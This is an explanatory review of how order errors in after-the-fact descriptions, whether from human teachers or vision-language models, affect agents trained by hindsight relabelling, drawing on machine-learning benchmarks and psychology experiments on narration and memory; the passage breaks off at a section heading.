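# Event-order errors in after-the-fact descriptions used to train agents

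## How does an agent learn from descriptions, and what counts as an order error?

Learning from descriptions trains an agent, such as a robot or a program that moves through a simulated building, to follow instructions in ordinary language. The agent acts first, and a teacher, who may be a person or a model, then describes what it did. The agent trains on its behaviour paired with that description, as if the description had been an instruction and the behaviour had carried it out. The method is attractive because describing what a robot did usually takes less skill than controlling it.

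The method works only to the extent that the descriptions are true, and a true description of a task with several steps has to get their order right. A teacher who names the right steps in the wrong order gives the agent a false example that nothing marks as false. A true description can also name the later step first, and a learner that has not yet mastered the word "after" may reverse the order. Either problem could lead the agent to do things in the wrong order. No experiment appears to have traced the whole process from a misordered description to a failed instruction, so the evidence covers each part separately.

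An execution is the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces in one episode. A description is what the teacher says about the execution after it ends, while a request is an instruction that the agent receives before acting. Event order is the order in which the steps happened, and order of mention is the order in which a sentence names them.

### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling trains an agent on its own execution, with a description of what it did in place of the original request. The idea predates its use with language. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay for agents that pursue goals such as a target position. Early in training, such an agent almost never reaches its goal or earns a reward. Hindsight experience replay replaces the goal with the outcome the agent reached, so a failure at one task becomes a success at another.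 In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts some tape in the bowl instead. The attempt fails the original request, but the robot can learn from it under the label "put the tape in the bowl". On a physical robot arm, 160 practice attempts with such relabelling raised the success rate on one task from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% for the same reinforcement-learning method without relabelling.

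In the original method, a program can read the new goal directly from the final state. This doesn't work for language goals because, as *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) explains, there is no clear way to convert a state into an instruction that the state fulfils, so a person or a model has to supply one. Earlier projects used human annotators, relabelling models that learned from a reward signal, and vision-language models (which take images or video along with text) that picked the best instruction from a list of candidates.

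Language also makes order errors possible, because a description of a whole path can put its steps in the wrong order. A label for a final state, such as "the block is on the table", has no steps to misorder. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) also distinguishes relabelling a final state from narrating a whole route, and its system is fairly representative of current practice. An agent walks through a simulated building, a vision-language model writes directions for the route the agent took, and the agent trains on its own actions given those directions, alongside corrections from an expert. This raised one navigation agent's success rate from 57.21% to 62.58% in buildings it had not seen in training.

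Since vision-language models sometimes invent things, Kim and colleagues weight each set of directions by a score for how well the text matches the video frames. The score averages over all the frames and, for each landmark in the text, uses the best-matching frame anywhere in the video, so shuffling the frames would not change it. The score can penalise directions for mentioning a sofa that was never there, but not for placing the sofa before the piano when the agent passed it after.

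### The activity-description protocol

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) studies the simplest form of the idea, in which descriptions are the only feedback the agent gets. The paper's training protocol is called ILIAD, and the algorithm that implements it is called ADEL. Training runs in episodes of four steps each, which the paper illustrates with an example involving a mug and a spoon.

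1. The agent receives a start state and a request, "bring a mug from the kitchen".
2. The agent acts. Its policy, π_θ(a | s, d), gives the probability of each action a in state s under instruction d, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. The result is an execution e = (s₁, a₁, s₂, …, s_H, a_H), with H as the time limit.
3. The teacher describes the execution: "bring a spoon from the kitchen".
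4. The agent updates its policy.

The teacher in this scheme is a probability distribution, P_T(d | e), over possible descriptions d of an execution e. The agent cannot inspect this distribution and receives only one description drawn from it per episode. A distribution suits order errors well because the same teacher may describe the same execution in the correct order one time and in reverse another time. The rate of order errors is then a property of P_T.

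For the update, ADEL keeps a store of every execution with its description and adjusts θ to maximise

Σ log π_θ(a | s, d),

where the sum runs over every state s and every action a that the agent took there, in every stored execution, and d is the description of that execution. In words, the update makes the agent's own actions more probable given the description. The original request drops out of this formula. After the episode with the spoon, the agent is likelier to fetch a spoon when someone asks for a spoon. It has learnt nothing directly about mugs, though it may have picked up something about "bring" and "from the kitchen" that it can reuse.

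An agent that starts with random parameters would at first produce executions too poor to learn from, so ADEL mixes in executions from a second source that ignores the request, such as random shortest paths through the house. Without this mixing, validation success was 0.0% in navigation and 0.2% in word modification, the other test problem.

Learning from descriptions requires neither demonstrations nor rewards. The agent has already acted, and the teacher supplies the request for which those actions were right. In a demonstration, the teacher supplies the right actions for a request, which requires knowing how to operate the agent. A reward measures how well an execution met the request, but a true description always fits its execution, so there is nothing to measure. The formal model of Nguyen and colleagues includes a reward function, but they use it only to evaluate the trained agent.

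The drawback is that the agent learns everything about language from the descriptions, so only other descriptions can contradict a false one. Later systems tend to be less exposed to this problem. Xu and colleagues keep the reward for the task that the robot was told to do, and they separately query the vision-language model to check whether an attempt completes the new instruction. Kim and colleagues keep the expert's actions.

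The derivation of ADEL shows where a false description does its damage. Write P for the true distributions, those that hold when an ideal agent fulfils requests. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an execution e is the right response to a request d, from start state s₁, is

P(e | s₁, d) ∝ P(e | s₁) · P(d | e).

The last factor is the probability that d was the request, given that e was the execution that fulfilled it. The agent has no access to it, so Nguyen and colleagues replace it with the teacher's P_T(d | e). The replacement is harmless if the teacher describes executions much as people would have requested them. Their convergence theorem, which covers only single-action tasks, assumes that the two distributions are identical. A teacher who misorders steps makes them differ, because P_T then assigns probability to descriptions that no ideal agent would have fulfilled with that execution.

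### What the 2021 experiments measured

In the navigation problem, the agent follows English directions through photorealistic simulated houses. ADEL succeeded on 31.9% of the test requests, against 32.0% for DAgger, an imitation-learning method whose teacher demonstrates the correct actions. In word modification, the agent reads a request such as "replace all n with c" and writes a regular expression, a short piece of pattern-matching code, that makes the change. ADEL succeeded on 89.0% of these requests and DAgger on 93.0%. Agents that learned from a numerical reward succeeded on 20.5% at best in navigation and 0.0% in word modification. To reach 30% validation success in navigation, ADEL needed about 406,000 episodes with descriptions, while DAgger needed about 45,000 with demonstrations.

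These 2021 results, from small networks with random starting parameters, show that an agent trained only on descriptions can do about as well as one trained on demonstrations of the same problem. However, the success checks are order-blind, meaning that they depend only on the final state and cannot detect steps done in the wrong order. A navigation run succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal, by any route, and a word modification succeeds if the output word is correct.

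The teachers were also simulated. Nguyen and colleagues considered human teachers too expensive and their feedback impossible to reproduce, so they trained language models on human-written requests paired with executions and had the models describe what the agent did. When an execution was close enough to the ideal one, the agent received the human request itself. Otherwise it received either a generated description that had passed a filter or an empty string. None of the human texts used to train the models came from someone watching an agent take several steps and then describing them. The navigation texts are directions paired with a correct route. The word-modification texts are closer to after-the-fact descriptions, since crowd workers saw words before and after a change and wrote a request to match, but they saw no sequence of steps. The models may have misordered steps in their own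 way, but the experiments did not sample the order errors that people make from memory, so the success rates don't show how well ADEL would handle them.

### Four descriptions of one execution

Suppose that a robot presses a red button and then a blue one. A teacher could describe this in at least four ways.

| Description | Named first | Order stated | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Press red, then blue" | red | red, blue | true, chronological |
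| "Press blue after red" | blue | red, blue | true, non-chronological |
| "Press blue, then red" | blue | blue, red | false, a reversal |
| "Press red and blue" | red | none | true, order left open |

Only the reversal is an error by the teacher. If the teacher describes this execution as "press blue, then red", the ADEL update makes the robot more likely to press red first when someone asks for blue first, and the better the robot learns from the pair, the more reliably it will reverse the requested order.

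"Press blue after red" makes a correct training pair if the robot pressed red and then blue, and a robot that learned only that sentence would learn it correctly. Errors can arise when it generalizes to other sentences. Suppose the robot has learned the colour words and their positions in the sentence, but not temporal connectives such as "before", "after" and "then", which state the order of two events. If its teacher says "red, then blue" half the time and "blue after red" the other half, the first-named button is pressed first in only half the examples, so the robot can't infer the order from position. If the teacher rarely uses "after", the robot may do well by assuming that events happen in the order they are mentioned. This order-of-mention strategy will make it get the occasional "blue after red" backwards.

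"Press red and blue" is true whichever button was pressed first, but a robot that reads "and" as "and then" will infer that red was pressed first. Here that happens to be correct. If the teacher had said "press blue and red", which is equally true, the robot would have inferred the wrong order.

"Press red after blue" is also false of this execution, but it names red first. A robot with the order-of-mention strategy would misread the sentence and learn the true order. The number of wrong lessons therefore depends on how the learner reads the descriptions, as well as on how many are false.

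Nguyen and colleagues encountered a true but misleading description in a word-modification task, though the problem didn't involve event order. An agent turns "embolden" into "emboldec" with an expression that replaces every n with c. A teacher who sees only the two words may truthfully say "replace the last letter with c", and the agent then associates that description with the wrong expression. Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by showing the teacher several word pairs at once. If the teacher also sees the expression turn "now" into "cow", the last-letter description no longer fits.

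The reversal counts as an error only against a standard outside the teacher, which here is the order of events. Some formal treatments have no such standard. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) scores an agent's response by the probability that the teacher would describe it with the words of the original request. Suppose a teacher is more likely to say "press blue, then red" after seeing red pressed first than after seeing blue pressed first. By this score, the best response to "press blue, then red" is to press red first. An agent that does this matches its teacher perfectly but presses the buttons in the wrong order for anyone who uses the words normally.

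*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to the standard that order errors require. It relabels failed runs of language-model agents that use websites and software tools. A new goal counts as valid only if the agent's observations support every factual claim the goal implies and two separate language models accept it. In the two-button example, the reversal fails the first condition and the other three descriptions pass it. That is the right division for judging a teacher, but it does not identify which descriptions are safe for a learner. Human raters put the precision of the relabelled goals at 97.1% on the WebArena benchmark, but this overall figure does not include a separate rate for order errors.

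### Counting disorder in longer lists

A description of two steps gives their order either correctly or in reverse. With three or more steps, a teacher can also get the order wrong in ways other than swapping two steps, and such a description is called a scrambling. There are two natural ways to measure how scrambled a description is.

One measure of order error is the share of step pairs that a description puts in the wrong order, which statisticians call the normalised Kendall tau distance. For example, suppose an execution has the steps [a0, a1, a2, a3] and a description gives them as [a3, a0, a1, a2]. Four steps make six pairs. The description wrongly puts a3 before the other three steps but keeps those three in the right order, so 3 of the 6 pairs are wrong, or 50%.

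The other measure is the fewest moves needed to repair the list, where a move takes one step out and puts it back somewhere else. This equals the total number of steps minus the size of the largest set of steps, adjacent or not, that are already in the right relative order. Here that set is a0, a1 and a2, so the measure is 4 − 3 = 1, and moving a3 to the end repairs the list.

The two measures can disagree about which of two descriptions is worse. The list [a3, a0, a1, a2] has three of its six pairs in the wrong order, but one move repairs it. The list [a1, a0, a3, a2] has only two wrong pairs but needs two moves. A complete reversal, [a3, a2, a1, a0], has all six pairs wrong and needs three moves. The number of moves is the better guide to how many mistakes the teacher made, since someone who recalls four steps correctly but says the last one first has arguably made one mistake. The share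 of wrong pairs is the better guide to how much false information about order reaches the learner, because that one mistake puts a3 on the wrong side of three other steps. In a longer list, one mistake can affect more pairs. If the last of ten steps comes first, nine of the 45 pairs are wrong, and one move still repairs the list.

Both measures assume that the two lists contain the same steps, so steps that the teacher forgot or invented need a separate count. Both also apply to the order that a description states, which can differ from the order in which it mentions the steps. If red came first, "press blue after red" is correct, but scoring it by word order would mark it wrong. "Press red and blue" doesn't state an order, so that pair should be counted separately as unspecified, not as right or wrong.

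## Why do people describe completed steps out of order?

A person who describes an execution out of order may misremember the order, or may know it and prefer to tell it differently, for example by starting with the last step. Showing the person a replay can help only in the first case. Most of the research on both causes is older than hindsight relabelling, and none of it involves robots.

### Telling a known order differently

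The study closest to a teacher describing an agent is *Deriving Time Lines from Texts* (Landhäußer, Hey and Tichy, 2014). It was part of a project to let people program in plain English by developing a system that turns descriptions into programs for Alice, a 3D animation environment built to teach children programming. To learn how people would write such descriptions, the researchers asked participants to watch a short animation and describe it in their own words.

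Participants probably understood the instructions. They saw an example animation with a sample description, and could pause and replay the animation they had to describe. The researchers supplied names for the objects and actions, and asked participants to leave nothing out and to give the actions in the correct order. They also gave a hint to set the scene first and then go step by step, and encouraged participants to check their texts afterwards.

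Seven people without programming knowledge and eight with programming skills wrote the first 15 texts, all about the same animation. According to Landhäußer and colleagues, the writers often ignored the request for a step-by-step description and used temporal expressions to shape the story instead. The researchers don't report a count or compare the programmers with the others, though one might expect programmers to be better at listing steps in the order of execution. The writers strayed from other instructions too. Some left out actions, such as opening a box before looking into it, and some wrote "bunny" in one sentence and "rabbit" in the next despite the fixed vocabulary. Others introduced objects only when the story needed them, so part of the opening scene appeared in the middle of the text.

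Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since the writers could replay the animation. Landhäußer and colleagues think that people tell a story that stresses the important parts, then fill in the remaining steps with phrases such as "before that". They say that people who report software faults do something similar, and tend to give whatever seems important first and add details as these come to mind. This is a plausible reading of the texts, but the researchers didn't test it, and a step that a writer held back for emphasis looks the same in the text as one that the writer forgot and added late.

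The paper's main example shows how much a true description can depart from the order of events. A cheerleader cheers, a penguin flaps its wings twice, the cheerleader turns to face it, and the penguin turns its head, flaps once more and glides away. The cheerleader then asks where it is going. The non-chronological version mentions the cheerleader's turn first, then the first two flaps, and only then that "at the beginning of the scene, the cheerleader cheers". It also mentions the closing question before the last flap and the glide. Its statements about order are all true, but a reader who ignored the temporal connectives and went by order of mention would get 5 of the 21 pairs of actions wrong, and would have to move three actions to correct the order.

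These texts cannot show how often people depart from event order unprompted, because the researchers sought more examples by making new animations and asking further participants specifically for non-sequential stories. The collection grew to ten animations and two static scenes, with several descriptions of each. The paper counts the temporal expressions in 24 of the texts, which the researchers used to test a program that recovers the order of events. Twenty of these texts describe two animations for which participants were asked to tell non-sequential stories, and they contain 150 temporal expressions, or 7.5 per text. The other four describe an animation called "Bunny" and contain 16, or four per text, none of which places an action outside the order of mention. Four texts are too few to contradict the claim that participants often abandoned step-by-step order, but they show that a text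 can contain several words like "then" and still be chronological.

Some of the 24 texts were false. The researchers checked them by hand and found that some writers had used so many temporal expressions that the text no longer matched the order of the animation. Others had left out actions or added ones that never happened. The paper doesn't count these errors, and most of the disordered texts probably came from people trying to tell the story out of sequence. But the writers who got the order wrong had presumably been able to check it, so a false description doesn't prove a bad memory. Someone who knows that red came before blue, and wants to start with blue, can pick the wrong connective.

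### What decides the order

People can say only one thing at a time, so a speaker with several things to report has to choose an order. Levelt (1981), in *The speaker's linearization problem [and Discussion]*, called this the linearization problem. How speakers solve it depends on what they are describing. A person describing an apartment takes an imaginary tour through it, while people describing events tend to keep to chronological order, as Levelt (1993) notes in an overview. A teacher's default should therefore be to name the steps in the order they happened, and each departure from that order needs a reason.

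Clark (1969), in *Language Acquisition*, proposes three principles that together govern which sentence an adult chooses to describe two events. One is that chronological order of mention is simpler. Another is that a sentence is simpler to construct when the main clause comes first and the subordinate clause, the one that begins with a word like "after", comes second. The remaining principle is choice of theme, where the theme is what the speaker has decided to talk about and so puts first. For a robot that pressed a red button and then a blue one, the principles sort the options like this:

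| Sentence | Order of mention | Main clause first? | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It pressed red, and then it pressed blue" | chronological | both are main clauses | red |
| "It pressed red before it pressed blue" | chronological | yes | red |
| "After it pressed red, it pressed blue" | chronological | no | red |
| "It pressed blue after it pressed red" | non-chronological | yes | blue |
| "Before it pressed blue, it pressed red" | non-chronological | no | blue |

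The principles can conflict. Most English temporal connectives, including "after", "when" and "since", introduce the earlier event. With these connectives, a speaker who puts the main clause first, as is easiest, names the later event first. Only "before" and "until" let a speaker put the main clause first and keep chronological order, and Clark considers "before" uncommon. She suggests that a speaker who starts from the earlier event will choose "red, and then blue" or "after red, blue", and a speaker who starts from the later event will choose "blue after red". If she is right, most of a teacher's non-chronological descriptions will have "after" in the middle, and an agent will hardly ever encounter a sentence like the last one in the table.

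Theme is the most likely reason for a teacher to start with the later step. Suppose someone asked the robot to press the blue button, and it pressed red first by mistake. The teacher was waiting for it to press blue, so "it pressed blue, after pressing red" is a natural description.

The experiments that Clark cites on theme concern single events. In a 1967 experiment by Prentice, participants saw a word for either the person acting in a scene or the thing acted on, and then described a picture of the scene. They tended to start their sentence with whatever the word had named, and used many more passive sentences when it was the thing acted on. An entry in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives a similar example. Speakers describing a picture of bees stinging a man may well begin with the man, because they prefer to mention humans before nonhumans. Clark extended the idea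 from words to whole clauses, so that an entire event can be the theme of a sentence. The extension is reasonable, but the picture experiments don't test it.

The support for the other two principles is uneven. Clark cites a 1930s study in which adults recounted the previous day's events in chronological order. Other evidence in her survey is weaker. In one experiment, every adult preferred "the boy fell off the bicycle and he broke his leg" to "the boy fell off his bicycle because he broke his leg". The second sentence reverses cause and effect, so anyone would reject it, whatever order of mention they preferred. By Clark's own account, the rule about main clauses depends on the model of grammar Noam Chomsky published in 1965. Her own data are recordings of fifteen children, aged about three and a half, at an Edinburgh nursery school. They learned "and then" first, main clauses followed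 by subordinate clauses next, and sentences that open with a subordinate clause last. That sequence fits her ranking of difficulty, but it doesn't show how often adults choose each form.

Convention also affects the order. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) point out that sports reports conventionally give the final score first, then the big plays in order of importance, and only then, perhaps, the scoring in sequence. A teacher who thinks of an episode in terms of its outcome may likewise describe the last step first.

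### Remembering the wrong order

Memory for order can fail in different ways, which produce different errors. The simplest case is serial recall, in which people see or hear a short list of unrelated items, such as letters, and immediately repeat it. An item recalled in the wrong position is usually placed close to the right one, so the typical mistake is a swap between neighbours. Random letters have no usual order, so a person's knowledge of the world doesn't make one swap more likely than another.

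People know how everyday routines, or "scripts", normally go. Bower and colleagues predicted that someone recalling a script that was presented with a few steps out of place would shift those steps back towards their usual positions.

In their experiment, twelve Stanford undergraduates each studied ten decks of cards. Each deck had 12 cards, with one action on each, and the students studied each card for five seconds. Half of the decks described routines with a usual order, such as going to a movie, and the other half described activities without one, such as the acts in the main ring of a circus. In the ordered routines, eight of the 12 actions kept their usual positions and the researchers shuffled the other four among the remaining positions. After the students had studied all ten decks, the experimenter shuffled the cards and asked the students to rebuild each deck in the order they had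 seen, guessing if necessary. The researchers planned from the start to discard the data from two decks, which left four of each kind.

Students returned actions to the exact position they had studied 50% of the time when the actions had kept their usual place, 18% when they had been misplaced, and 30% when the activity had no usual order. Random placement would give about 8%, so the students remembered something about where the misplaced actions had been, but knowing the routine made them worse at placing these actions than having no routine. They also tended to shift the misplaced actions toward their usual positions. Returning all four to those positions would have taken 13.5 steps on average, and the students moved them 6.44 steps that way, or about 48% of the distance. The comparable actions in the circus-like decks, which had no usual order, moved 0.92 steps. The difference between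 the two kinds of deck was statistically significant, but the exact size of the drift is uncertain because there were so few students and scripts.

An average of 48% might mean that most misplaced actions moved about halfway, or that some moved all the way and others didn't move. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a false memory from a good guess. Bower and colleagues allow for both, since a student who had forgotten the order could have guessed from how such things normally go. The difference matters in practice for a teacher, because someone who is guessing may know it and could say "I'm not sure which came first", while someone with a false memory has no reason to.

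An earlier version of the experiment failed. The researchers had scrambled all 12 actions of each routine, and the students rebuilt the decks almost at random, with no drift towards the usual order. They said afterwards that they remembered the actions as "all mixed up" and had tried to produce an equally mixed-up order. Familiarity with a routine apparently affects recall of its order only if people believe that the sequence mostly followed the routine.

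Drift can put more pairs of steps in the wrong order than a neighbour swap does. Suppose a robot packing a cup sticks the label on the box first, then opens the box, puts in the cup, adds padding, closes the box and tapes it. The usual order is the same except that the label goes on last. A teacher who swaps two neighbouring steps might say the padding went in before the cup, which gets one of the 15 pairs of steps wrong. A teacher whose memory drifts all the way to the usual order will put the label last, which gets five pairs wrong. Drifting halfway would get two or three wrong. Either mistake can be repaired by moving one step, but drift also hides the one unusual thing the robot did.

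Unusual steps may be easier to remember, but a teacher who remembers that the robot labelled the box can still put the labelling in the wrong place. In another experiment by Bower and colleagues, 24 students read six stories about routines and then wrote down what they remembered. They recalled 53% of the interruptions, such as a menu that the diner can't read, compared with 38% of the ordinary actions. Among the interruptions, they recalled simple errors, such as a waitress bringing the wrong dish, least often, at 42%, which was not reliably better than ordinary actions. These scores measured only whether students remembered an event, not when it happened.

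Later researchers treat the effect of scripts on remembered order as well established. In an article on memory for events, Flores, Bailey and colleagues cite half a dozen papers from 1979 to 2012 for the general finding that script knowledge distorts memory, including memory for order. The card experiment used written sentences, though, whereas a teacher watches the steps happen.

In *Familiarity and organization of action memory in adults and young children*, Loucks used videos of an actor switching back and forth between two goals. Loucks tested memory with priming, which measures how strongly one item brings another to mind. Adults had organised the actions in memory more by goal than by actual sequence. A further experiment suggested that putting the actions into words did not cause this pattern. Young children showed no clear tendency either way.

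Organising steps by goal would also produce order errors. Suppose a robot fills a kettle, lays a plate, switches the kettle on and lays a fork. A teacher who thinks in goals may report that it filled the kettle and switched it on, then laid a plate and a fork. The only wrong pair is the plate and the switching on, so the report looks the same as a neighbour swap, even though the error didn't happen because the two steps were close together. Grouping disturbs more pairs when each goal has more steps. Loucks measured associations in memory but didn't ask people to recount the sequence, so we don't know how often they would get it wrong. Some people might remember the interleaving quite well and leave it out to keep the story simple.

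### Seeing the wrong order

In some cases the error arises before memory has had time to fade. *Time Reordered*, by Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, describes a 2013 experiment in which people played a computer puzzle game until they had learned that one event caused another. The players then watched a clip in which the effect came first, and most reported the order that fitted the rule they had learned. Bechlivanidis stressed in PsyPost's *Study on the psychology of causality finds inference can take precedence over perception* that the players had clearly witnessed the events, which happened very close together.

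A similar illusion occurs without training. In an ordinary chain of collisions between three shapes in a row, A hits B and then B hits C. If C moves just before B, adults typically remember the order as A, B, C. In *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints*, Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which 607 participants indicated when B and C moved. Participants placed B, the presumed cause, too early and C, the presumed effect, too late, even though they paid full attention and watched repeatedly. The researchers conclude that the error arises in perception itself.

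The illusion has limits. *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing of Cause and Effect* reports that perceived order shifted to fit cause and effect when objects moved, but not when they changed colour, even though most participants could explain which colour change was supposed to have caused which. The shift also occurred only within a short window of time. Most steps in a robot's task take seconds, so people are unlikely to see them in reverse. The illusion could matter when events happen almost at once, for instance if a cup tips over an instant before the robot's arm knocks the tray it stands on. A teacher might sincerely report that the arm moved first, and watching again might not correct the mistake.

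### Describing a robot seconds after watching it

No one appears to have measured how often people make order errors when they describe a robot's actions right after watching them. How much of this research applies to people who teach robots this way is therefore a matter of judgement, and the answer differs for research on how people recount events and research on how they remember them.

The evidence on telling applies fairly directly to teachers. The people who described the animations could check every detail, knew that the text was meant for a computer and had instructions to keep to the correct order, yet many of them reportedly still told it differently. A short delay would not have changed that. But they were writing, so they had time to plan or revise elaborate sentences, while a teacher who speaks aloud can only add "oh, and before that it opened the drawer". A cheerleader frightening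 a penguin also invites storytelling in a way that a robot sorting blocks probably doesn't. Teachers may therefore depart from the correct order less often than these writers did, and more of their departures may be afterthoughts.

The memory experiments apply less well to teachers' descriptions. In the card experiment, students rebuilt each deck at least ten minutes after studying it, and worked through nine other decks in between. A teacher who has just watched one short execution has much less to remember. With three or four steps, memory may rarely cause order errors, and those it does cause are perhaps more likely to be swaps of adjacent steps than steps placed far from their true position. A ten-minute household task would be harder to remember, even if the teacher described it immediately.

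Teachers also tend to watch many attempts at the same task in one long session. Bower and colleagues found that the more stories people had read about the same kind of routine, the more often they wrongly recognised actions that a given story had never mentioned. The researchers didn't test whether memory for order suffers in the same way, but someone who has watched thirty attempts to make tea could plausibly describe the steps of one attempt in the order of another.

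Drift also requires the task to have a usual order. Pressing coloured buttons has none, so memory errors there should have no consistent direction. Even for a task with a usual order, such as making tea, the failed experiment with fully scrambled routines suggests that a teacher who watches an untrained robot act haphazardly will not mistake it for someone making tea properly. The risk is probably greatest later in training, when the robot does most things in the usual order and occasionally gets one wrong. If it switches the kettle on before filling it, a teacher may report that it filled the kettle and switched it on, which credits the robot with the correct order when it followed the wrong one.

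## How often do automatic describers get the order wrong, and why?

Vision-language models now write many of the descriptions that agents train on, and their order errors have partly different causes from people's. A model can still see the frames while it writes, so forgetting explains few of its errors. It also has less reason than a storyteller to mention a step late for effect, though it learned to write from people who do. Published error rates range from zero to well over half. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks researchers set, and some from the age of the models.

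### Tests of event order

*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the order of events in a video. Its benchmark, VECTOR, uses videos made by joining short, unrelated clips, such as someone swimming and someone eating spaghetti. The clips have no usual order, so a model has to get the order from the video. In the main task, the model lists the actions in each video in order, choosing from 20 possible actions. An answer counts as correct only if the whole list matches.

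Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Burn After Reading*, tested 38 models on sequences of pictures from cartoons, films and photo albums, most of them five pictures long. Their benchmark, TempVS, has three kinds of question. A model judges whether a statement such as "A happened before B" is true of the pictures, picks the correct order for shuffled sentences, or picks the correct order for shuffled pictures. To stop models from relying on what usually happens, the researchers removed the many true-or-false and sentence-ordering questions that at least two of three text-only language models answered correctly without the pictures.

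Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested 38 models in *WOVEN*, using clips from a video generator. The ordering questions give a model shuffled frames from a single action and four possible sequences to choose from. The adjacency questions require it to identify the frames immediately before and after a given frame.

| Task | Chance | Humans | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VECTOR: list four actions | about 0% | 85% | 80% (GPT-4o) |
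| VECTOR: list eight actions | about 0% | 80% | 59% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| TempVS: judge a statement about two events | 50% | 83% | 60% (InternVL2.5-26B-MPO) |
| TempVS: order captions to match pictures | 20% | 89% | 86% (InternVL2.5-78B-MPO) |
| TempVS: order pictures to match captions | 20% | 78% | 54% (InternVL2.5-78B-MPO) |
| WOVEN: order shuffled frames | 25% | 93% | 63% (Intern-S1-Pro) |
| WOVEN: find a frame's neighbours | 25% | 92% | 32% (Llama-4-Scout) |

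The VECTOR scores understate how well the best models ordered actions. Ahn and colleagues also measured the share of actions a model named at all and the share it named in the right relative order. The difference is the share of actions that would have to move to correct the order. On videos with eight actions, GPT-4o named 92.4% of the actions and had 91.9% in the right relative order. That is a difference of about 0.04 actions per video, so at most 4% of its lists can have contained an order error. GPT-4o failed on 48% of these videos, so in nearly all of its failures it had left out an action or named the wrong one. By the same calculation, at most 8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's lists can have contained an order error.

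Small open models had trouble with order. The best of the eight that Ahn and colleagues compared with their own model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision. On eight-action lists, it named 79.6% of the actions but had only 57.9% in the right relative order, so correcting the order typically meant moving one or two of them. It got 23% of the four-action lists entirely right and 0.3% of the eight-action lists.

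In TempVS, models often misjudged the order of events even when they recognised the events. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged only 60.1% of statements about order correctly when it had matched both events to their pictures, compared with 58.3% overall. Models seem to struggle to compare the order stated in a sentence with the order of the pictures. Wording made some difference. The five best models averaged 63.8% on statements with "before" and 61.0% with "then", where the events are mentioned in chronological order, and 59.6% with "after" and 56.7% with "earlier", where that order is reversed. They did worst on statements with no connective, averaging 53.6%, mainly because they accepted too many of them, judging 72.9% of the true ones correctly but only 34.4% of the false ones.

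Events close together were harder to order than events far apart. Averaged over 13 models, accuracy on two-event statements rose from 54.3% for neighbouring pictures to 58.7% for pictures four places apart. The WOVEN results are similar. Eleven leading models all did better at ordering than at adjacency, by a median of 20.7 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% on ordering but 27.0% on adjacency, close to guessing. Fan and colleagues conclude that models recover the coarse order of a movement but not its fine detail. If so, a model's typical order error should be a swap between moments close together, much as it is when people recall a short list. But the frames in WOVEN all come from within one action, such as an arm reaching for a cup, while a teacher mostly needs the order of whole steps.

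Several of these numbers are also out of date, because GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and most of the models in TempVS date from 2024. In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real videos of people handling objects. They showed each model four or six frames and asked which of two actions came first. When the order could be determined from the frames, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.7% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 96.8%, and the best open model, Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning, 95.0%. On these questions, an answer of "unclear" counted as an error, so GPT-6.1 Sol reversed the order in at most 2.3% of its answers.

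### An audit of captions

In all of these tests, a model answers questions about order. A describer writes down what happened, and the best measurement of that task gives a much lower error rate. For *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 800 hours of one volunteer's daily life through camera glasses, at one frame per second. Gemini models captioned the recordings in 30-second windows, using the frames, a gaze trace, on-screen text and a speech transcript. The captions are short first-person statements with start and end times, such as "I open a WeChat notification", and cover about five seconds on average.

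The researchers then randomly selected 180 fifteen-second clips containing 613 caption segments, and four annotators independently checked them for errors. The annotators found no reversals but flagged 11 segments (1.79%) for temporal displacement, which presumably means the caption put an action at the wrong time without swapping it with another. They flagged more segments for other errors, including 37 for the wrong action, 33 for the wrong object or text, and 29 for leaving out an event.

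Captions of this kind may still contain occasional reversals, even though this sample of 180 clips had none. With about 3.4 segments per clip, the sample contained only around 430 pairs of neighbouring segments that a caption could have swapped. If one clip in 60 contained a reversal, a sample this size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably well under 2% of clips, far below the error rates in the table.

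### Why captions do better than answers

A captioning model receives the frames in the correct order and can describe them as it goes. The WOVEN questions and the picture-ordering questions in TempVS shuffle the frames first, so the model has to work out the order itself. Low scores on those tasks show a weakness in understanding how scenes change, but they are a poor guide to how often the same model would misorder a description. Judging whether a statement about order is true is also different from writing one, and is closer to checking somebody else's description.

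A describer can also choose what to mention. A model that cannot tell whether a lamp came on before or after a notebook opened might mention only the lamp, and an annotator would record at most an omission. Someone answering a multiple-choice question about the order of both events has to pick one. In the audit, omissions outnumbered displacements by almost three to one, though there is no way to tell how many of the omissions involved doubt about order.

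The reported error rate also depends on whether researchers count pairs of steps or whole lists. If a model reverses 1% of neighbouring pairs, about 7% of its eight-step lists will contain an error, because each list has seven such pairs.

Finally, the clips differ in content. A student's day consists largely of ordinary activities in their usual order, so a model that assumed this order would rarely be wrong. The events in the VECTOR videos have no usual order, and the filtering in TempVS removed many questions that general knowledge could answer. A partly trained robot falls in between, since it does only some things in the usual order.

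The figure that applies to a teacher therefore depends on how the teacher works. If it captions an execution in short, timestamped windows with a frame every second, the audit is the better guide. But hindsight relabelling usually needs one instruction for the whole execution, and writing one from a few dozen frames is more like the list task in VECTOR. None of these studies gives an error rate for writing a single instruction this way.

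### Frames that leave the order open

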